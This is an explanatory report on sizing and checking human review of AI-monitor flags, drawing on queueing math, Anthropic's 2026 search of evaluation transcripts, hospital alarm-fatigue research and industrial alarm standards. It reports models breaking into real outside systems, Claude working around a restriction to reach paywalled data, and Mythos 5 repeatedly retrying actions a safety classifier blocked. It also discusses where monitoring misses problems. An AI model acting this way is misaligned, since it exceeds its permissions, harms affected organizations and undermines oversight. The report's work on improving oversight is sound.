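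A team can also start from the reading time it has and work backward. If a flag takes six minutes to read and the team can spare 40 hours a week, it can read 400 flags a week. With 100,000 sessions a week, the false-positive rate then has to stay below about 0.4%. If the monitor's actual rate is 1%, the team will need to improve the monitor, raise its threshold, add a filter, check fewer sessions or find more readers. Raising the threshold, adding a filter or checking fewer sessions will probably lower the share of real problems that reach a person.

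### Anthropic's search for evaluation incidents

Anthropic faced this problem on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026, when it searched its old transcripts for cases where models had broken into real systems. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the first search on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had found the first three incidents, which involved six runs.

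To get through about 141,000 runs that quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search them. The search missed the batch containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

A workload forecast would not have revealed this gap, because the number of transcripts is one of its inputs. Any such search should start by checking that the list of transcripts is complete.

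The wider scan of 481 million transcripts included training records and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Its first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. Reading those at two minutes each would take one person about 307,000 hours, or about 232 years at 30 hours a week and 44 weeks a year.

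Two minutes is also far too short to review a transcript as long as those behind the four incidents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts instead and again found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs.

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, not for incidents. A transcript that contained a web address belonged among the 9.2 million even if the model did nothing wrong, so dividing seven by 9.2 million does not give the stage's precision, and the 1.9% is not its false-positive rate. A broad first stage that takes little compute makes sense when the harm requires a condition that is easy to detect. For example, a model cannot break into an outside company's systems without reaching them. The risk is that the condition is present but leaves no trace that the first stage can detect.

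The second search found the four incidents again, which is mildly reassuring about its recall. However, Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and all four came from evaluations built by the same partner. A different kind of incident might have been harder to find.

The count also depends on what Anthropic was looking for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe. In some of them, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. A team that also wants to find behavior like this will have a higher base rate and more transcripts to read carefully.

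A search can also leave few enough transcripts for people to read. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept from its human-feedback contractors, who had been working without biological misuse classifiers, and 62 of the flagged transcripts were not from deliberate testing. Even at half an hour each, one person could read all 62 in a week.

### Why queues grow before a team reaches capacity

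A one-off search produces a fixed number of flags, while a monitor on live traffic keeps producing more, at an uneven rate. If one reviewer can finish 10 flags an hour and an average of 9.9 arrive, the reviewer has enough time in total, but flags will eventually wait for hours.

The simplest queue model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has a short formula for this. If an average of λ flags arrive per hour and the reviewer can finish an average of μ per hour, the average time from a flag's arrival to its completion is:

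T = 1 / (μ − λ)

With a capacity of 10 an hour, the formula produces these results:

| Flags arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to completion | Average number of unfinished flags | Time to clear 60 extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 | 30 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 | 120 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 | 600 hours |

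Going from 8 flags an hour to 9.9 adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the average time 20 times as long. This happens because a reviewer cannot use quiet periods to get ahead. If no flags arrive between ten and eleven, that hour is lost, and the reviewer still falls behind when 15 arrive between eleven and noon. Only spare capacity reduces the backlog, and at 9.9 flags an hour it amounts to one flag every 10 hours.

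The formula assumes that flags arrive independently and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that one reviewer works without stopping, takes the oldest flag first and reads every flag, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The results are long-run averages, and at 9.9 flags an hour the queue would take months of steady traffic to settle at its average. If flags arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, the queue has no long-run average. At 11 flags an hour, the backlog grows by about 24 a day.

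Some flags also take much longer than the average. At 8 flags an hour, about 37% take longer than the 30-minute average and about 14% take longer than an hour. A team with one reviewer could accept only about four flags an hour if it wanted to finish 95% of them within 30 minutes, the time in which OpenAI's more serious alerts reach a person. The reviewer would then have nothing to read 60% of the time. If a manager sees this as waste and assigns more flags, the team will miss its 30-minute target.

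Sorting flags by urgency requires far fewer resources. Suppose one of the eight flags that arrive each hour is urgent, and the reviewer takes it next after finishing the current one. Urgent flags then take about 11 minutes on average from arrival to the end of review, and the rest take about 33 instead of 30. Even at 9.9 flags an hour, the urgent ones take about 13 minutes. This works only if the monitor correctly identifies urgent flags. An emergency mislabeled as non-urgent would wait about 11 hours at that higher rate.

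Reading times probably vary more than the formula assumes. Suppose 95% of flags take three minutes each and the other 5% take 63 minutes. The average is still six minutes, so the reviewer can still finish 10 an hour. But with eight arrivals an hour, the average time from arrival to completion rises from 30 minutes to 75, because flags behind a long transcript have to wait. A team should record how long its slowest reviews take, as well as the average. It might also give long investigations to someone who isn't working through the queue.

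### Bursts of related flags

Flags are also likely to arrive in clusters, because one cause can trigger many of them. An agent that cannot complete an action may keep retrying it, a fault in one evaluation may affect every run, and a new model may have a habit that the monitor flags. Industrial control rooms have long dealt with this problem, which engineers there call an alarm flood.

One session can produce a large burst of flags. Anthropic estimated that its coding agent's classifier for blocking dangerous actions would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the transcript mentioned above. In a few replayed segments, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar, and the classifier blocked it again. If every denial in a session of 1,881 actions raised a separate flag, the session would produce more than 1,200 flags. A reviewer reading 10 an hour would need about 124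 hours to get through them.

Smaller bursts also cause delays. If flags always arrive in groups of k, and the groups arrive at random, the queue model's average time from a flag's arrival to its completed review is multiplied by (k + 1) / 2. For groups of 10, the multiplier is 5.5. With a reviewer who receives an average of eight flags an hour, the average time would rise from 30 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes, with no increase in the total amount of work.

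The last column of the table helps check whether a team could recover from a bad day. If 60 extra flags arrive at once, a reviewer who normally gets eight an hour can read only two of the extra flags each hour, so catching up takes 30 hours of reading time. For a reviewer who normally gets 9.5 an hour, it takes 120 hours, or about three working weeks. These figures assume that each flag needs its own review. If the flags share a cause, the reviewer may be able to deal with them together, which is a good reason to group flags by session before forecasting the workload.

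The model also leaves out how people respond to a long queue. They may skim flags, or close familiar-looking ones unread. This shortens the queue and the waiting times, but the team may be missing more real problems than before. A team that tracks only the size of its backlog could mistake this for progress.

A company can keep its queue from growing and its wait short by reading a fixed number of transcripts and discarding the rest, as Anthropic does when its researchers read about 50 a week from their internal monitoring. The discarded flags can include real problems, so such a team needs to measure how many it misses this way.

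### From flags to staff

This example uses invented figures to estimate how many people are needed to read a forecast number of flags. The monitor from the first calculation raises 1,018 flags a week. At six minutes each, reading them takes about 102 hours. At 40 hours per person, three people seem to be enough.

That answer assumes that people can read all day without a break and that the flags arrive when they are at work. Suppose that 14 flags an hour arrive during office hours, when employees are running agents, and 3.6 an hour arrive at night and on weekends. The team lets people read for at most 45 minutes of each hour, a rough limit meant to counter the decline over a long watch. Each reader can then finish 7.5 flags an hour. The team plans for 80% of that, or six an hour, to keep the queue short and leave room for bursts.

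| | Weekday office hours | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 40 | 128 |
| Flags per hour | 14 | 3.6 |
| Readers on duty | 3 | 1 |
| Reader-hours per week | 120 | 128 |

Keeping the queue staffed at all times takes 248 reader-hours a week. If eight-hour shifts overlap by half an hour so that readers can hand over unfinished cases, the team has to pay for about 264 hours. If vacations, illness and training leave each employee 44 working weeks a year, a 40-hour job provides about 34 hours in an average week, so the team needs eight people. More than half of the reader-hours go to nights and weekends, when fewer than half of the flags arrive.

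If most flags can wait until morning, the team can manage with fewer people. Four readers working office hours can finish 1,200 flags a week, which requires five employees to allow for absences. But about 229 flags will be waiting on Monday morning, and another 57 will build up each night. If flags arrive evenly within each period, the readers will not clear the backlog until Wednesday afternoon. That may be fine for a monitor that looks for sloppy behavior in finished work, but it is bad for one that looks for stolen credentials, which someone could use all weekend.

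The team would still need someone on call for urgent flags. The job is easier if software can contain the problem first, as Anthropic's escape classifier does by ending the task before a person responds. The person on call can then concentrate on finding out what happened. The schedule also needs some slack, because one person cannot be on call every night, and someone who spends half the night on an incident should not have to read transcripts the next morning.

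Weekend cover also has to include people with the authority to act on flags, such as by contacting a victim or shutting down a system. If the team can't reach those people until Monday, reading flags on Saturday gains little. In July, Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified its evaluation partner and the affected organizations on Monday. The company may have needed those days to confirm what had happened, so the dates alone don't show that it lacked weekend staff.

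A team that can read all its flags in an average week can still fall behind in a busy one. Suppose a new model doubles the number of flags for one week, to 2,036. The four office-hours readers finish 1,200 and carry over 836. In a normal week they have time for only 182 more flags than arrive, so they need more than four weeks to catch up. Companies usually know when they are about to release a model, so they can arrange extra readers in advance and decide which flags to leave unread if there are still too many.

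## Checking whether a team is already missing real flags

A flag that a reviewer closed by mistake looks the same in the records as one closed correctly. A team with a short queue may therefore still be missing real problems, and it has to search for them. Hospital researchers have studied a similar problem by counting alarms, judging which were true, and filming nurses to measure how long they took to respond. AI companies can copy most of these methods and can also plant test cases, which is much harder to do with patients.

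### Counting alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The bedside monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

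A count like this depends on which alarms it includes. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by a US health agency, wrongly derives 187 from the full total of more than two million. That total includes silent alarms, which the 187 leaves out, and works out to about 1,250 per occupied bed per day.

To find out how many alarms were true, four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm against written criteria. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if any of seven electrical tracings showed a heartbeat. Pairs of them rated 300 randomly chosen alarms twice and agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

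One patient accounted for 45% of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The share of false alarms also varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. An AI team should likewise break down its figures by monitoring rule and by agent, because one malfunctioning agent can dominate an average.

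A true alarm did not always call for action. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 of the alarms were true. Only 12 of those were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded, so their figures do not show how many emergencies the staff missed. However, they found that several alarms preceded each of the month's 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests.

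### Timing nurses' responses

Christopher Bonafide, a physician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, led two studies that filmed nurses at work. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The team placed small cameras in patients' rooms and at the nurses' station, then matched the footage to a time-stamped list of alarms. They measured response time from the start of an audible alarm until a clinician entered the room or looked at the central display.

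The team called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and staff either intervened or consulted a colleague, or should have done so. This definition depends partly on what the staff chose to do, so an unnecessary treatment could make an alarm count as actionable. The timing also has a weakness, because many alarms also reached the nurse as text messages, and a nurse who read one and rightly decided to stay put would look slow to respond.

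The pilot study captured 5,070 alarms in 210 hours, and nurses responded more slowly after exposure to more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The larger study covered 551 hours, 100 children and 38 nurses. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in that study were actionable, but recent exposure to nonactionable alarms had no effect on response time.

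Other factors did affect response times in the larger study. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* also reports that responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, and that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, so the long delays were mostly for alarms that could wait.

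Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found that when no nurse was in the room in a Dutch unit for newborns, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. But the nurses carried devices that displayed the alarms, and they used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go. The most common type of alarm typically lasted 10 seconds. A low response rate is therefore poor evidence of missed emergencies unless someone also checks which alarms needed a response.

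### What the hospital studies show about cause

Alarm fatigue could explain the pilot's result, but so could other factors. A nurse with very sick patients may hear more alarms and also be too busy to answer them quickly. A nurse may also have learned that one child's sensor keeps slipping off. Bonafide's team ruled out some of these explanations by filming the same nurses in different conditions and adjusting for factors such as staffing, but it could not randomly assign nurses to noisy or quiet shifts.

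The larger study's null result doesn't rule out alarm fatigue either. With only 50 actionable alarms, the study had little chance of detecting a delay in the responses that mattered most. A two-hour window also can't reveal a habit that builds up over months. The nurses knew about the cameras, which may have made them respond faster. MacMurchy and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because they had no response times for unfilmed nurses.

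Later research has not settled the question. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a survey of intensive care nurses, found only weak correlations between their alarm fatigue and the reasons they gave for missed care.

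An experiment can test whether false alarms reduce accuracy by randomly assigning some people to receive more of them. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes one in which 51 people each judged 50 security alarms. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other. Because assignment was random, differences in workload or experience would be unlikely to explain a large gap in accuracy between the groups. But each person in the 86% group saw only seven true alarms, so missing one lowered that person's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

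### What analysts mean by "false positive"

Before a team measures its false positives, it has to decide what counts as one. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers, where analysts watch for attacks on an organization's computers. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centers.

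The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from what they called benign triggers. A benign trigger is a correct alarm about something the organization has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. They attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers, which may help explain why Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. The 99% in the title is not a measured rate, because the researchers recorded analysts' impressions instead of counting alarms. The centers were also not a random sample.

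AI monitors also produce benign triggers, such as flags on staged tests or on an agent that uses a powerful credential with permission. Reviewers should record these separately from monitor errors because the remedies differ. If the monitor misread the transcript, the team needs to improve the monitor. If the agent had permission, the team might add an exception, but it should check later that the permission still applies.

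### What to log

An AI company's software can record what happens to each flag, so the company doesn't need cameras. Filming the Philadelphia nurses and analyzing the video cost $311 per hour of footage. For each flag, a team should log when it arrived, who opened it and when, what they decided and why, and when someone acted on an escalation. The team can then calculate how many flags each reviewer handles, how long decisions take and how many flags nobody opens.

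*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that a team can use to check whether it is missing real flags. The first is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, which the team can get directly from its log. The second is how much a reviewer's accuracy has fallen since the start of a shift. To calculate this, the team needs to know which flags were real.

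Speed is harder to interpret because a reviewer who closes a flag in 20 seconds may be skimming or may recognize a harmless pattern. The team can use unusually fast decisions to choose flags for a second review, but it shouldn't rank reviewers by how many flags they close. Some security centers judge analysts that way, which puts analysts under constant pressure to close cases.

The log should track each flag until someone acts on it. In 2013, attackers stole card data from customers of the retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that new security software detected the malware and the company's analysts in Bangalore picked up the alarm, which was then escalated to a center in Minneapolis that took no action. The analysts there may have distrusted the software because false alarms were common, but that is a guess. A team that rechecked only its closed flags would not find a failure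 like this one.

### Re-reading closed flags

To find mistaken closures, a team can draw closed flags at random and have a second person read them without seeing the first decision. Mixing in some flags known to be real also helps, because people miss more targets when they expect few.

If a share p of all closed flags are real problems, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones include none is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

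When p is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 1% or more of the closed flags were real, a sample of 300 would include at least one at least 95% of the time. If the second reader finds none, the team can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no real flags found, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of flags sampled.

The table shows the upper limits at 95% confidence, with reading time at six minutes per flag.

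| Closed flags re-read | Reading time | Limit if none are real | Limit if one is real | Limit if two are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 hours | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 30 hours | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 300 hours | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even if no more than 1% of closed flags are real, a team could be missing a large share of the real problems that reach it. Suppose that over three months a team closes 13,000 flags and correctly escalates 130 real problems. If it re-reads 300 closed flags and finds no mistakes, up to 1% of the 13,000, or 130 flags, could still be real. The reviewers might therefore be missing half of the real problems that reach them. To show that they miss no more than a tenth, the team would have to re-read about 2,700 closed flags without finding a mistake.

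The calculation also assumes that the second reader never misses anything. If the second reader overlooks 30% of real problems, as the radiologists did with cancers in ordinary practice, the 1% limit rises to about 1.4%. A team can check this by having two people read some of the same flags, but their rate of agreement can mislead. If 98% of flags are harmless, two people who close everything without reading it will agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, perfect agreement. Drew and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.86.

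A random sample of closed flags may contain few from a rule that seldom fires. If a rule for stolen credentials produced only 20 closed flags, the team can re-read all of them and sample the flags from other rules. When it estimates the overall share of mistakes, it has to weight each group's share by the total number of closed flags in that group.

### Sampling unflagged sessions

Closed flags provide no information about the problems a monitor fails to flag. A team can look for these in unflagged sessions, but real problems are usually so rare there that random sampling finds almost nothing. In the earlier example, the monitor missed two real problems among 98,982 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 300 would have about a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them. For an even chance, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 sessions, which would take about 2,900 hours at six minutes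 each.

A small random sample is still worth reading, because it can reveal a common behavior that nobody wrote a rule for. If agents do something in 1% of sessions, 300 random sessions will probably include it. To find rarer problems, the team should concentrate on riskier sessions, such as those that scored just below the threshold, involved sensitive credentials or were flagged by another monitor.

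Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the monitor has flagged 150 real problems, and the team identifies 5,000 unflagged sessions as risky. The team reads 300 of these at random and finds three real problems, which suggests about 50 in the whole group. The monitor's recall would then be about 75% (150 of 200), or lower if the other unflagged sessions also contain real problems. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the group could plausibly contain anywhere from 10 to 145 real problems.

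### Planting known cases

To measure how well screeners detect weapons, airports add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a planted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added these images to 2.9% of bags.

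Each screener had to see about 100 images before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This was true only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

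Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real skill, although an earlier study found the link in only one of its two data sets. But screeners at one airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may make the method less effective.

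An AI team can plant transcripts from past incidents in the review queue, with names and details changed, or record new ones in which an agent misbehaves on instruction. Planted transcripts should be as long and messy as real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. Someone who doesn't review the queue has to keep a list of planted cases, so that nobody bans a user or phones a supposed victim because of one. Reviewers should be told soon afterward whether they judged a planted case correctly, because they seldom get that feedback on real flags.

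A test case added to the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers, while one added to ordinary traffic also tests the monitor and any filter. If the monitor flags 90% of the cases added to traffic, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 70% of the ones that reach them, then the whole process catches only about half.

The team also needs to plant enough cases to measure its detection rate reliably. Anthropic's result, four of five planted transcripts caught, is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. A team that receives 1,018 flags a week could match the airport's rate by adding about 30 planted cases each week. With five reviewers, each would see about 100 planted cases in four months, which is enough to give a first indication of who needs help but not enough to justify penalizing anyone.

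The team can also use planted cases to test whether overload causes misses, by randomly placing some early in a shift and others after a long run of harmless flags. If reviewers catch fewer of the late ones, fatigue or the run of harmless flags is probably the cause, since the cases are otherwise comparable. The team would need about 80 cases in each position to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60%, which would take roughly five weeks of planting at that rate.

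Planted cases show how well the team catches the kinds of problem it thought to plant. The monitor and the reviewers could both still miss an unfamiliar kind.

### Comparing the monitor with employee reports

OpenAI checked its coding-agent monitor against problems that employees had reported themselves. This seems to take less work than other tests, but the share of reported problems that the monitor also flagged will usually overestimate its recall, because obvious problems are easier for both employees and the monitor to spot. The estimate is fair only if employees are equally likely to notice the problems the monitor catches and the ones it misses.

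Suppose agents cause 100 real problems, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are well hidden. The monitor flags all of the obvious ones and 10 of the hidden ones, so its recall is 70%. Employees report 12 problems, all obvious. The monitor has flagged all 12, so its recall appears to be 100% when measured against those reports.

The sample is also small. Even if those 12 reports were a random sample of all real problems, the monitor could still be missing up to 22% of them, at 95% confidence. Security centers also have few known cases. Yang, Iyer and Wang studied 115 million alerts that one center collected over four years, but had independent records of only 11 successful attacks from that period. A detector that caught all 11 could still have a true miss rate as high as 24%.

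Missed emergencies are easier to discover in a hospital, where staff will usually find out about a cardiac arrest even if no alarm sounds. An agent that quietly copies a credential may leave nothing for an employee to notice. Employee reports are more useful when they describe a problem the monitor did not flag, because one confirmed case proves there is a gap in the monitoring. The team can then turn the transcript into a new planted case.

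## Deciding which signals should interrupt a person

Most flags can wait in a queue, but a few are urgent enough to interrupt someone. Engineers who design industrial control rooms have spent decades working out which signals those are, largely because of accidents in which operators received a flood of alarms and still did not understand what was happening. In their main procedure, alarm rationalization, a team justifies each alarm by naming the harm it could prevent and what the person who hears it should do. An AI company can use this procedure almost unchanged, but the numerical targets that go with it are harder to transfer.

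### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a panel light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Part of the reactor core melted. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, gives a rate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for major incidents like this one. Their source is a personal communication about nuclear plants in general, so the figure is only a rough guide.

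On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. As the operators tried to restore normal operation, a valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid backed up and flooded the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, and the explosion that followed injured 26 people.

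The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before it. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Because 87% were rated high priority, the ratings barely helped the operators choose which to read first. The operators also had no screen showing the whole process. Comparing how much liquid was entering and leaving the vessel would have pointed to the blockage, but they had to piece this together from separate displays.

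Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three of the investigators' recommendations. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, they should get no more alarms than they can effectively monitor, and the safety of the plant should not ultimately depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

The alarms were one of several causes. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to think, but the screen would still have shown the wrong position for the valve. The investigators also criticized the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

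### How many alarms an operator can handle

HSE commissioned a survey to see whether other plants had the same problems as Texaco. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. They also found practical remedies that had worked elsewhere, provided the company paid for the engineering time. Human Factors 101's summary of the full report says that Texaco's problems were widespread and preventable.

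Finding out how many alarms operators can handle takes an experiment, not just a survey of how many they receive. In Uhack (2010), *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline through ten scenarios, with the alarms either listed by time or grouped. Performance dropped severely as the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by two people involved in the research, adds that response times were no different at one, two, five or ten alarms. At 20, the volunteers kept up their response to high-priority alarms by neglecting the low-priority ones, and they did better when the display grouped alarms by priority.

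The volunteers were students, each scenario lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than in a well-run plant. The researchers therefore repeated the test with working refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who faced 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour at a time. These professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at the highest rate because 30 alarms in ten minutes allow only 20 seconds for each, so an operator who needs 26 finishes about 23 and leaves seven waiting.

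The professionals and the students performed about equally at 10 alarms per ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were roughly twice as fast. A team that tests its reviewers on a quiet day could therefore miss those who would struggle on a busy one.

Both studies left out the operator's other duties, such as monitoring the process and talking to colleagues, so a working operator would probably fall behind sooner.

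Stanton and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of alarms from the effect of the share that mattered. In their experiment, 45 people sorted scrolling messages from a power plant while also comparing rotated shapes. Between 2% and 10% of the messages were targets, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds. People detected targets less accurately when messages appeared every second, but the share of targets made no measurable difference.

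This seems to conflict with the evidence that people miss more targets when they are rare. But each of the nine groups had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had to classify every message, whereas a person who no longer trusts an alarm can ignore it.

The same paper reviews earlier attempts to cut the number of alarms. In one simulator study, a new system removed 80% of the alarms and color-coded the rest, yet operators took longer to bring the situation under control and made more adjustments. Another study also found no improvement. Stanton and colleagues suggest that seemingly redundant alarms can help an operator follow what is happening. If they are right, a team should stop unimportant flags from interrupting people but keep them visible to anyone investigating a serious one.

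### What the industrial standards require

Three documents now guide most of this work. The first is EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The current edition is the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The other two are the American standard, ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

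The most important rule in alarm management guidance is that an alarm must require a response. Siemens (2021), in a guide to ISA-18.2, advises engineers not to configure an alarm if ignoring it would have no unacceptable consequence. EEMUA has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, so a signal that fails this test can be classified as one of those instead. HSE adds that each alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

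The standards also give numbers, which have different kinds of support.

| Subject | Published figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate for one operator | Fewer than one alarm per ten minutes is the goal, two is manageable, five is probably too many | Expert judgment. Students in the later experiment did not slow down until after ten |
| Rate after a disturbance | Fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Expert judgment, with some later support from the student experiment |
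| Alarm flood | Starts above 10 alarms in ten minutes, ends below five | The start has similar support. The end is a convention |
| Spread of priorities | 5% high, 15% medium, 80% low | Expert judgment. Researchers used this split with the professionals but did not test it separately |

The target alarm rates were set about a decade before the experiments. Chemical Processing concludes that the targets are conservative, so operators at a plant that meets them should be able to cope. The magazine Chemical Engineering is more cautious and warns that people can handle 10 alarms in 10 minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple.

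AI flags are rarely simple, and a reviewer may need six minutes to read even a short transcript, whereas the professionals in the experiment needed less than half a minute per alarm. At six minutes each, two flags in ten minutes, a rate EEMUA considers manageable, would take 12 minutes to read. An AI team should therefore calculate its limit from its own reading times.

A low alarm rate does not guarantee that people will respond. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 that killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That is only two or three alarms every ten minutes, so the operators may have had time to respond but no longer saw a reason to.

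The 5/15/80 split is useful mainly as a warning sign. If most alarms are high priority, as at Milford Haven, the label no longer helps anyone choose which to handle first. But a team shouldn't relabel a dangerous alarm just to meet the quota. In AI monitoring, many of the low-priority 80% should probably not be alarms, because they can wait in the ordinary queue.

### Temporary suppression

Operators sometimes have a good reason to silence an alarm, such as maintenance on the equipment that triggers it. In industry, temporarily silencing an alarm is called shelving, and a well-designed system restores the alarm automatically after a time limit. IEC 62682 also covers records of shelved alarms, reviews at shift changes, and checks for alarms suppressed without authorization.

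*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) describes a particle accelerator where operators had to remember which alarms they had bypassed to suit each experiment. Some kept personal lists, and one operator forgot a bypassed alarm until something else in the system looked wrong. The guide recommends letting the control system keep track of these special conditions.

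An AI team might temporarily suppress the alarm for stolen credentials during a staged attack. It should limit the suppression to the accounts used in the test, record who requested it, and set it to expire when the test ends. The monitor should still record flags while the alarm is off. At Anthropic, an exception left contractors without biological misuse classifiers for about 11 months. An expiry date would have forced someone to reconsider that exception, and separate logging would have left a record to review.

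### Grouping alarms during a flood

Removing unnecessary alarms does little to prevent alarm floods. ISA, the organization behind ISA-18.2, warns on its blog that a plant can lower its average alarm rate this way and still leave the operator without help in an emergency, because many individually useful alarms can go off together.

Alarms that appear together often have a single cause. In the simulated chemical plant that *OperAItor* (2026) uses to test AI agents as operators, one equipment fault can set off several alarms, and acknowledging an alarm does not fix the fault. An agent that treats each alarm as a separate problem may therefore respond badly. Skilled people seem to look for the common cause. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which seven alarms appeared at once and a skilled operator never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one.

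Control systems can group related alarms and mark which came first. An AI team could do the same by raising one alarm per session, with the first flag at the top and a count of the rest. If an agent runs into the same block a thousand times, the person on call gets one interruption instead of a thousand. The team also needs to group alarms by cause, since ten agents using the same leaked password in ten separate sessions are one incident.

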